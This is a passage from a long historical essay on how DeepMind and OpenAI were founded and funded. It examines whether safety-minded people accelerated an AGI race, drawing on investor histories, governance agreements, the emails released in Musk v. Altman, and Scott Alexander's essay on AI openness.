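Almost nothing seems to have been published on how a non-profit would behave once it needed capital. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have a level of ability and choose a level of safety, but they have no budgets, investors or employees with shares. Those omissions are reasonable in a short paper on another subject, but a founder could have read it carefully without learning that a charity might have to choose between its original structure and staying in the race.

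Bostrom did have one idea for designing a company to resist its investors. He suggested that firms adopt a "windfall clause", under which profits above some enormous threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year, would go to all of humanity. OpenAI's 2019 profit cap seems related. But the clause only covers what happens to profits after a company succeeds, and does nothing to stop investors from rushing it beforehand. Bostrom recommended the clause partly because it would cost firms almost nothing to adopt, and a rule that restrained investors would very likely cost more.

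However, founders could learn about corporate control without AI researchers. When Google went public in 2004, it issued two classes of shares so that its founders would keep control, and any decent corporate lawyer could have explained how that worked. So although the AI literature didn't cover the subject, the knowledge was available to founders who thought to ask for it.

The remaining gap is publicity. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a series of posts from about 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, listed as an open question whether there was "no such thing as bad publicity" for reducing AI risk. He also listed how to recruit talented people and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that work on Friendly AI could go slowly.

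Parts of an answer had already been published. In a 2011 paper on information hazards (harms that true information can cause), Bostrom described an "attention hazard", in which talking about a dangerous idea increases the risk even if the idea is already public. Shulman and Armstrong had argued that states would push AI research harder if they took an intelligence explosion seriously and distrusted their rivals. From these ideas, a reader could easily have inferred that a book about how AI could give its owner control of the world might attract people who would like to own such an AI. Muehlhauser's question shows that people in the field had at least wondered about something like this, but nobody seems to have worked out how large the effect would be or what to do about it.

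The gaps in knowledge before 2015 were of different kinds. Hardly anyone could have known the cost of computing. The work on openness and publicity was feasible, but nobody had finished it. The knowledge about corporate control existed outside the field.

### How small the field was

The same few authors recur in the work described so far. Shulman wrote or co-wrote four of the pieces from 2009 to 2013, and nearly everyone else was at MIRI or Bostrom's institute at some point. Yampolskiy, at the University of Louisville, is the main exception. So fewer people were working on strategy than the survey's 250 references suggest, since the survey also covered technical proposals for confining AIs or designing them to be safe.

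MIRI was moving away from strategy by then. Muehlhauser explained why in an October 2013 discussion, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to build safe systems, not "from a philosopher's chair". He also hoped that people attracted by the mathematics would go on to think about strategy, and he said other organisations, including Bostrom's institute, were now doing the work MIRI had given up. The change may have been sensible for MIRI, but it left strategy to a handful of people in the two years before OpenAI was founded.

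Strategic research on AI had little funding until 2015. In January that year Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, which the Future of Life Institute, a new charity led by the physicist Max Tegmark, would distribute. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a centre for strategic research under Bostrom. The institute announced it in July, five months before OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion. The grant came too late to show whether more strategic research would have prevented the early backfires.

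### Who had read it by 2015

Publication shows that an idea was available, which is much weaker than showing that anybody believed it. For example, Yudkowsky thanked Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, for comments on the 2006 draft of his chapter. Yet in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument for the conclusion. He had to construct one himself, and it didn't persuade him.

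Goertzel's complaint was partly about presentation, so a clearer statement might have persuaded him. It's also possible that no statement would have, given what he wanted to do. The same doubt applies to most of the people below, and we can't resolve it by knowing what they had read.

Amodei took part in the 2013 conversation, years before he joined OpenAI or started Anthropic. He heard Muehlhauser describe a reading group for the nearly finished draft of *Superintelligence*, a book that was "all about the strategic picture". He also challenged Yudkowsky on a technical point. He supposed that Google might, within 10 or 20 years, build a system that could see about as well as the human visual cortex, and he doubted that an AI using such a component would necessarily be dangerous. He evidently knew the people and the arguments well, and his reasons for disagreeing with some of them had nothing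 to do with money.

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that building AI was like summoning a demon, and that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. These remarks show that he took the danger seriously, but not what he thought of Bostrom's pages on racing. A person can be very impressed by Bostrom's argument that AI is dangerous without having thought much about his argument on racing. If anything, someone who fears AI but has no view about how rivals would respond has a motive to found a lab.

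Several founders also had a chance to hear the arguments in person at a conference on the future of AI, which the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The several dozen attendees included Bostrom, Musk, Sutskever and all three founders of DeepMind. After that weekend, it would be hard to claim that the leading figures of either company had never met anyone who could explain the race problem. But the organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat what others had said, so the guest list is evidence of little more than the founders' access to people who could explain it.

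Altman's opinions are better documented. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended *Superintelligence*. The next month he called for governments to regulate its development, adding that once they became serious about it they were "likely to out-resource any private company". Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, quotes this remark approvingly in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*.

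Tomasik expected the US government to dominate AI unless progress was too sudden or the developers managed to hide. He based this on the government's success with the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In the forum version of *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, he therefore looked for remedies in trade, democracy and better relations between states. He noted that the race would be pointless if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

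If Altman really expected governments to take over, he had a respectable reason to think one more private lab would not affect the race much, and Shulman and Armstrong's work on states would have done little to correct him. That would be a failure of strategic knowledge, even though he had read the most important book on the subject. But he had also told the public in February that this technology might kill everyone, and by December he was helping to run a company that intended to build it, as the incentives explanation would predict.

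His reading of Bostrom's book doesn't show whether the failure was one of knowledge or incentives, because Bostrom didn't clearly advise staying out. OpenAI promised in its announcement to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". That is close enough to the common good principle that the founders could have sincerely believed they were following Bostrom's advice. But Bostrom had offered the principle as a rule for whoever developed superintelligence, and the report he co-wrote the year before his book came out had recommended fewer teams.

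## DeepMind's founding and sale, and how far safety-minded people caused the race

DeepMind's founders started too early to have read most of that literature, though Legg had heard much of the case for caution from Yudkowsky.

### The first investors

Émile Torres, a philosopher and harsh critic of the AI safety movement, traces Legg's links to Yudkowsky in the Salon article *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Legg contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001. Its advertised subjects included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point at which AI starts redesigning itself and soon far surpasses humans. At University College London, Legg met Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer who was studying memory and imagination. Suleyman, Hassabis's friend since their schooldays, joined them.

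In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky had co-founded with Thiel and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. The journalist Hal Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and that he really needed one minute with Thiel. Hassabis says he used the minute to talk about the balance between the bishop and the knight, because Thiel played chess, and that this got him a second meeting. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, credits Yudkowsky with the introduction. By Hodson's figures, Thiel invested £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million.

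Thiel, who wrote the biggest cheque, wanted AI sooner and wasn't investing out of fear. At the 2009 summit he had said that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long. Papers about the danger would probably have made little difference to him. They might have swayed the people who ran the summit, who could have declined to invite Hassabis and lost almost nothing. It's unclear whether that would have stopped him. He was persistent, but other investors kept asking him what his product was, and he had no answer they liked.

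Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, did invest in DeepMind while fearing the technology. Torres dates the investment to 2011 and says Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced Tallinn of the danger. In August 2011, Tallinn told a conference in Copenhagen that an AI superior to humans would wipe them out, that he had no doubt people would soon build one, and that he wished more people would think about the risk. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a blog post, reported his remarks the next day. Its author had no stake in the matter, so the post is better evidence of Tallinn's beliefs than anything he said once DeepMind was famous.

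Torres asks why people who are so worried about the race don't stop taking part in it. The question is fair, but DeepMind already had Thiel's money. If Tallinn had not invested, the company would probably have gone ahead with one fewer safety-minded owner.

### What Legg knew in 2011

A few months after Thiel's investment, Legg answered an online interviewer's questions about AI risk. He gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. If people built it badly, he put the chance of human extinction within about a year of its arrival at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He ranked AI as the top risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

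He also said that awareness of the danger was too low, but that raising it could do harm as well as good. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race, which would likely be bad. So by 2011 he had at least considered how others would react to a warning, though in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky he had not mentioned how they would react to a new project.

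He did not say whether a successful AGI company might have the same effect. When the interviewer asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was near, Legg suggested a machine that could learn to play a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it understood from one to another. In 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned Atari games and outplayed people at some of them. It couldn't transfer much, and Hodson writes that it would have failed if the bat in one game had been slightly higher on the screen. But it was good enough to attract Google, the sort of company Legg had worried about.

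This is probably the clearest piece of missing analysis in DeepMind's early history. A working demonstration is likely to alarm or excite a large company far more than an essay does, and Legg was one inference away from saying so. That inference required no data on AI, though he may have made it privately and gone ahead anyway.

Hassabis hoped DeepMind would prevent a race by bringing the best AI developers together in a single team, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. People sometimes likened this idea to the Manhattan Project. In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis pictured a secluded research centre where elite scientists would work only on safe superintelligence. Hassabis has also said he always imagined pausing as the systems approached superintelligence, so that mathematicians of Terence Tao's calibre could examine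 them.

If this plan had worked, founding DeepMind would have reduced racing, and the d in the founder's sum would have been negative. But the plan required other people with talent and money to accept someone else's leadership, which was always going to be difficult because people who want to build AGI tend to have strong opinions about who should be in charge of it. *Book review* blames the plan's failure on the egos that AI attracted. So the founders' mistake may have been that they didn't know enough about other people's incentives. Studying how scientists and investors behave when a big prize is in sight might have helped more than another paper on superintelligence.

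### Whether DeepMind had to sell

According to Mallaby, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, though according to other accounts his firm did so later. Musk invested about $8 million in 2013 and has since said he did it to monitor AI's progress. He also bragged about the investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. *Book review* says this may have helped prompt Google's interest and, if so, Musk helped speed up the progress he meant to monitor.

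Histories of DeepMind disagree about whether it needed a buyer. Hodson says it didn't, because it had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. Mallaby describes increasingly uncomfortable funding constraints and a founder who disliked spending time raising money.

They can both be right, because surviving cost much less than pursuing AGI. In 2017 DeepMind spent £200 million on staff alone, a hundred times its entire first funding round. *Theme Park*, the biggest hit Hassabis had worked on, had brought in roughly $80 million by 1999, and the game studio he founded closed in 2005. Games might have kept a small laboratory open, but they could hardly have covered DeepMind's spending in 2017.

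Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk tried to buy the company too. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power, whereas it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money without Thiel. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for somewhere between $600 million and $650 million.

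Hassabis's stake of about 21% gave him a large financial reason to sell, but it doesn't explain why he refused the highest bid. He seems to have wanted computing power and the freedom to do research. Those count as incentives if he wanted them for the pleasure or glory of making the discovery, but not if he wanted them because he believed a careful scientist should make it first.

*Book review* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. No such example existed in 2013. A strategist could have told Hassabis that selling would tie DeepMind to a company with products to defend, but could not have confidently told him that he had an alternative.

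### The ethics board

The founders understood the problem of control well enough to bargain over it, and they spent much of 2013 doing so. Of DeepMind's leaders, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for a board to oversee ethics and safety. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, under the control of an Ethics Board, and Google could not take over the intellectual property on its own. By 2019 nobody had published the members' names, but another source said all three founders were on the board.

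As written, this was a strong safeguard, and Hodson's source insisted that it was more than a cosmetic concession. But it covered a technology that nobody had yet built. Meanwhile, Google was the sole shareholder and funded DeepMind, which lost £282 million in 2017. Most of the choices that affect a race, such as how fast to hire and when to release a product, come long before anyone agrees that AGI has arrived.

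Mallaby recounts that a DeepMind safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended, heard DeepMind's plans, and later that year backed OpenAI. By Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and they had used what they heard to double-cross him. It isn't clear whether this was the board in the contract, but the attempt at oversight seems to have given DeepMind's plans to the backers of a future competitor.

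In a smaller case, Suleyman started a health division in 2016 and appointed an Independent Review Panel of eminent outsiders, which had no legal powers. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the event said he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. They said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, though DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, thought the panel was more radical than Bracken had expected because its members could speak freely.

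In November 2018 DeepMind announced that Google would absorb its health division, giving its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent.

After the sale, the founders' influence came mostly from their staff and their reputation. Many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook. Successes such as AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, also made it awkward for Google to mistreat DeepMind. But they made DeepMind more valuable too, which gave Google another reason to keep it.

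Hassabis tried to get DeepMind out of Google anyway. When Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, he asked for DeepMind to become a standalone unit, as Google's self-driving car project soon did. Executives including Ruth Porat, who ran Alphabet's finances, refused because they considered AI too strategic, and they pointed out that DeepMind's only customer was Google. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, he and other leaders told staff that they still planned to break away, but they never managed to. After ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

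By then the founders almost certainly knew that a parent company could endanger a safety plan, since they had spent years trying to break away from Google. They lacked bargaining power, having given up most of it when they sold the company in 2014. Research might have helped them before the sale by showing which promises they could still enforce once Google controlled the money, but it could have done little afterwards.

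Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed over dinner that if either laboratory got close to AGI, it should tell the other and the two should then work together, so that neither would cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to continue alone, for reasons that had nothing to do with Google's power. He apparently believed he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely, but his rivals believed the same about themselves.

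### The companies that needed no warning

The analysis so far depends on the assumption that DeepMind and its successors mattered a great deal to the race, but there is considerable evidence that large companies were moving into AI anyway.

Google had started its own deep-learning project, later called Google Brain, in 2011. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. They used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers, and trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. That December they auctioned their three-person company, which had no products. Google outbid Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, paying $44 million.

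Baidu, China's largest search company, opened a deep-learning institute in January 2013 and hired Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, the next year. Facebook set up a laboratory under Yann LeCun in December 2013. These companies could see without Yudkowsky's help that software that recognised faces and speech would be valuable. Page had apparently thought about AI for much longer. His father studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Hodson reports that early in his career Page said he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

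It is less clear that cheap computing would have advanced the whole field anyway. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Danny Hernandez, an early OpenAI researcher, helped show that the computing used in the largest training runs grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2017. Over five years that is a factor of 100,000, whereas a halving in the price of computing every two years would account for less than a factor of six. The rest came largely from people deciding to spend more and run many more chips at once, and the biggest run of the period was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The growth in computing is therefore partly a result of safety-minded people's projects, so it can't simply count as evidence that those projects made no difference.

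The commercial laboratories were also competing to improve photo search, speech recognition and advertising, which are narrower goals than AGI. When Altman tried to recruit people for an AGI project in 2014, many were reluctant. Fortune (2025) reports his claim that it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was" that year, and that people were afraid to talk to him.

Altman has an obvious reason to remember himself as a lone pioneer, and Google had already paid more than half a billion dollars for a company whose stated goal was AGI. Thiel had found DeepMind too mainstream two years earlier. Perhaps the best way to reconcile the two accounts is that deep learning was already fashionable among investors, but most researchers were still embarrassed to talk about AGI. If so, safety-minded people contributed little to the boom in neural networks but did quite a lot to make AGI its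 goal.

### Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky

Altman made the best-known statement of the opposite view. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside what respectable people would discuss, and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

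Altman was in a position to know about the decision to start OpenAI. He was repeating what others had said about DeepMind's funding, though the story of the summit supports him. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else is a judgement, and a strange one if it ranks him above Hinton. Altman was also teasing a man who had spent months blaming companies like his for endangering everyone, and he would be a little less responsible for the race if Yudkowsky had caused it.

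People with less to gain have said similar things. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI in general. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good.) Alexander Berger, who helped lead the movement's largest funder, relayed this view in a 2021 interview. He didn't say Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad, but he thought the movement hadn't grappled with the possibility.

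Torres goes furthest, arguing that there probably wouldn't be an AGI race without the people warning of doom. But elsewhere in the same article they make a more careful claim, that without Yudkowsky's summit DeepMind might not have got started "or at least not when it did". Torres's evidence is mostly about who met whom and who paid for what. It supports the careful claim much better, because it shows how these particular companies began but can't show that nobody else would have started similar ones.

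A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a LessWrong post, made roughly this objection. They accepted that OpenAI had sped up AI, but thought most advances came from people who barely understood the warnings. They asked whether there was any other example on OpenAI's scale. Someone else argued that if AGI is possible, market forces will produce it sooner or later, so the only choice was whether anyone would warn the world first, even if the warning brought AGI closer.

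### Three alternative histories

If DeepMind had never existed, Google would still have had Google Brain and Hinton, and Page would still have been interested in AI. But Google would have had fewer people whose declared purpose was AGI, and probably no AlphaGo in 2016. OpenAI might not have existed either, since Musk backed it largely because he feared Google and DeepMind, and several of its early staff had worked at DeepMind. Anthropic came out of OpenAI, so it might not have existed either. However, Altman wanted an AGI project for his own reasons and might have found another wealthy backer.

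If DeepMind had existed but OpenAI had not, much of the science would have been the same. In 2017 Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and published it for anyone to use. But Google was reluctant to release a chatbot, and *Book review* notes that DeepMind underestimated how much it could gain simply by making models larger, and fell behind for a while around 2019. Without a competitor pressing Google to release a chatbot, a few more years could easily have passed before the public saw anything like ChatGPT.

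ChatGPT's timing was partly an accident. Mallaby says OpenAI rushed it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. He thinks the incentives to proceed gradually collapsed once consumers embraced ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". Accurate information about Anthropic's plans might have delayed the release, though it is hard to believe OpenAI would have waited long.

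In the remaining case, the founders read the same arguments, decide that the world isn't ready, and start their companies four or five years later. This would probably have delayed AI by much less than that. DeepMind's greatest advantage was hiring early, often in Europe, where Google and Facebook weren't yet looking. By 2015 those companies would have employed many of the same people. A late DeepMind would have had a smaller chance of being first (the q in the founder's sum), and more of the leading researchers would have worked for companies that cared less about safety. By 2022 two of the largest AI safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and it isn't obvious who would have paid for them otherwise.

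The main defence of what the founders did is that AGI was coming anyway, and might otherwise have come from a hedge fund, or from an advertising company whose leaders had never heard of AI risk. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. *Book review* disagrees. It argues that Altman and Musk triggered the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China, and that people who now cite China are rationalising a competition they wanted anyway. It cites nuclear non-proliferation treaties as proof that more hostile countries have cooperated. Musk's dislike of Google also came partly from a late-night argument at a party, where Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. If the race depended on that one argument, it doesn't look inevitable, but there were many other rich people whose quarrels could have started one.

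The evidence best supports the view that safety-minded people brought the AGI race forward, perhaps by a few years, and chose many of its contestants. The evidence that they started a race that would otherwise never have happened is much weaker. Nobody can measure how much sooner the race began because of them, since that depends on how soon Google would have pursued general systems without rivals, and Google's own executives probably couldn't have said.

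Bringing a race forward can still do serious harm. To use invented numbers again, suppose that each extra year of preparation before the race lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, so starting three years early adds 6 points, and that starting a race that would never otherwise have happened adds 30. A founder who starts the race three years early, and is 90% sure that it was coming anyway, should expect to add 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 30 = 8.4 points. More than a third of that comes from the 10% chance that the founder is wrong. "Somebody will build it anyway" is therefore a weaker excuse than it sounds, even when it is very likely true.

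The 2 points a year could be too high or too low. Only a handful of people worked on AI safety in 2012, so a year of delay then would have allowed less safety research than a year of delay now. Chips also get cheaper during a delay, which lets latecomers move faster. But a few more years might have given governments time to learn what AGI was before companies had spent billions on it.

Nearly all the testimony about these years comes from people who already knew the outcome. Hassabis told his chess anecdote after he had become famous. Musk described his investment as a way of keeping an eye on AI in a June 2014 interview, after DeepMind had turned down his bid and sold to Google. Most of the 25 people Hodson interviewed were anonymous, and Hassabis declined to talk. Legg's interview and the blog post about Tallinn are more valuable because they date from 2011, and they show that both men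 feared extinction while they were building or funding AGI.

The historical record also omits anyone whom the warnings stopped. Some people presumably read Yudkowsky, thought about starting an AI company, and decided that it was too dangerous. They founded no company, and nobody has written their history.

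## What OpenAI's founders wrote to each other, 2015 to 2019

There is a much better public record of what OpenAI's founders were thinking than of what DeepMind's were, because Musk sued OpenAI and his co-founders Altman and Brockman in 2024. He accused them of abandoning the charitable mission he had paid for, and the case made dozens of private emails, texts and notes public. The founders wrote most of these before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out, so they show what the founders thought at the time, without hindsight.

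The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026 and lasted three weeks. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted their finding and dismissed the case. The court never decided whether the founders had betrayed OpenAI's mission, so the verdict is not evidence either way. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

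The lawyers also chose which documents the public would see. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required them to publish exhibits as the court admitted them. But both sides were arguing about money and control, so an email about AI risk that helped neither side was unlikely to become an exhibit.

Each side also quoted selectively. In one filing, Musk's lawyers quoted notes from a call as showing that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes, in which Musk was asking how to move from a non-profit to some kind of company. OpenAI's own selection of emails (2024) left out a remark by Brockman that Hassabis had created an industry group "to steal OpenAI's thunder". The remark appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released correspondence.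 Some passages are still redacted, and several emails end with an arrangement to talk by phone.

### Founding, May to December 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

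In his email, Altman asked whether AI could be stopped, not whether one more lab would bring it sooner. He could have been right about the first and still have made things worse. He didn't mention how Google might react (the d in the founder's sum), so the email looks mostly like a case of missing knowledge, which someone could have supplied by asking him one question.

It also weakens the defence that Altman expected governments to overtake any private lab. Two months after he wrote that, he was treating Google as the main rival. He may have changed his mind, or never connected the two ideas.

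In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The lab would start with seven to ten people and try to "create the first general AI". Safety would be "a first-class requirement", and a board of five, including Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use the technology when the right use wasn't obvious. Altman had considered his employees' incentives, and wanted to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator shares so that their earnings would not depend on what they built. This was a sensible answer to the profit motive, but it didn't address the wish to be first, which was the lab's mission. He also proposed to hold back a letter calling for AI regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

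The founders also designed some safeguards that autumn. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a running list of the trial exhibits, describes an October email in which Altman proposed a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned a bylaw requiring the directors' consent before the lab released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Like DeepMind's agreement with Google, these rules dealt with a dangerous system after somebody had built it, and did not limit how fast the lab would try to build one.

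Musk answered the October email by saying that governance was critical, because he didn't want to fund something that went in "what turns out to be the wrong direction". So he was worried about a backfire before OpenAI opened, though he seems to have seen it as a question of who would be in charge. In November he wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He had given $10 million for AI safety research that January, so he knew of at least one way to act that didn't involve building AGI.

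Musk also proposed the $1 billion figure in the announcement. Brockman, who was doing much of the hiring, had written a draft, and Musk told him they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. Musk promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He eventually gave $38 million. Brockman's notes from November 2017 record Musk complaining that he had provided 70% of the cash and that people whose names were on the website hadn't contributed. If he had already given close to $38 million by then, cash donations totaled about $54 million, roughly a twentieth of the announced sum.

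Musk chose the $1 billion figure for how it would sound to the people OpenAI wanted to hire, not because anyone had worked out what AGI would cost. It was a competitive move, so I would attribute it to incentives.

On 11 December 2015, hours before OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The following February, Brockman reported that the founding researchers, who had accepted $175,000, had each received another $100,000, and that he had asked them to promise him personally that they would ignore rival offers.

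Money plainly didn't attract most of these researchers. Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. But the founders now had direct evidence that a rival would react to them, and they treated that reaction as a hiring problem. A bidding war makes a lab more expensive to run, and therefore more dependent on whoever can pay, though it doesn't by itself make anybody careless about safety.

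### Hassabis's warning, January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis emailed Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for safety, and that there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to an essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The version in *OpenAI Email Archives* hides the sender's name, but the court's copy, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Demis Hassabis emails Elon Musk* (2026), shows it.

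The essay was Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which he had posted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI's announcement. It opens with a parable in which a group of rich and clever people in 1920 worry that the first country to get the atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a bomb that needs no uranium, and send the instructions to every household so that nobody can monopolise it. But anyone who builds the device slightly wrong blows up a hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

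Altman and Musk had told an interviewer that many AIs in many hands would keep any villain in check. Alexander thought they were worrying about the wrong thing, because they assumed that whoever had a superhuman AI could control it. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who is faster because he skips the testing. The best hope is that most of the talented researchers work for Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and run the AI untested, so openness lets the least careful person in the world decide when it is first used.

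How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves and how hard it is to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, sharing prevents a monopoly and does little harm. Alexander was more worried about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI goes from the intelligence of a cow to something far beyond human in about a month. In that case there would be no period when everyone had a useful AI of their own, and researchers could learn little about the later system by testing the cow-level one. He thought this was possible because evolution took millions of years to get from cows to early humans, but humans then took only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons.

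He then asked what harm openness was supposed to prevent. He argued that governments and competitors had already coped with one dominant company, Microsoft. A company could become strong enough to defeat the US military before anyone noticed only in a hard takeoff, and OpenAI's plan didn't work in that case. He thought even Google taking over the world would be much less bad than extinction. That comparison treats the risk of dictatorship rather lightly, since a permanent one would also be a catastrophe, and it was what the founders said they feared most.

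AI has since improved over years rather than in a single month, which weakens the part of Alexander's essay that depends on a hard takeoff. Bill Hibbard had already questioned that premise in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replying to Alexander that he believed the first human-level AI would require large computing resources. If only a few organisations can afford the computers, Dr. Amoral can't simply download the plans and run the AI himself, though he may still work for one of those organisations.

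Alexander ended by wondering why people who had read Bostrom and were worried about AI would do this. He hoped they knew something he didn't. Failing that, he hoped they had made a simple error, which he expected such people to correct quickly. But from talking to people in the field, he had the impression that competition was heating up and that everyone was abandoning other values to avoid being overtaken. He thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation". Both explanations, a failure of knowledge and a failure of incentives, were therefore public within a week of the launch. Hassabis sent Musk the link.

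Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues six minutes after it arrived. Sutskever, one of the two students who had won the ImageNet contest with Hinton, answered within the hour. He summarised the hard-takeoff argument accurately and didn't dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in OpenAI, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for recruitment for the time being. Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

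This is probably the clearest example in the emails of knowledge that the founders had and set aside. Sutskever understood the objection well enough to restate it, but he gave a reason for continuing, which was that openness helped the lab compete for staff. He had a reasonable case if the danger lay only in the last stretch before AGI, since early openness then did little harm and a plan to stop later was consistent. Brockman told a magazine's fact-checker much the same in March, including that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately, but he didn't mention recruitment.

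OpenAI did become less open, as Sutskever had said it should. By then secrecy also suited its investors, so either strategic beliefs or incentives could explain the change. Musk complained in his lawsuit that OpenAI had effectively become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft, and Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI published Sutskever's email to show that Musk had agreed with it.

Sutskever left out the essay's point about competition. He wrote as though the danger would begin when AI was close, but a race causes harm earlier, because rivals hurry in response to current progress. Nobody else on the thread mentioned competition either.

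Nobody on the thread said that Hassabis was just protecting his lead, though the founders could have used that as an excuse to ignore him. He ran their main rival and had apparently been trying to outbid them for staff three weeks before. Sutskever responded to the argument itself, and Hassabis had made that easier by pointing to an essay by someone with no company to protect. The thread gives little support to the theory that warnings failed because founders distrusted the people giving them.

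### Fear of DeepMind in 2016

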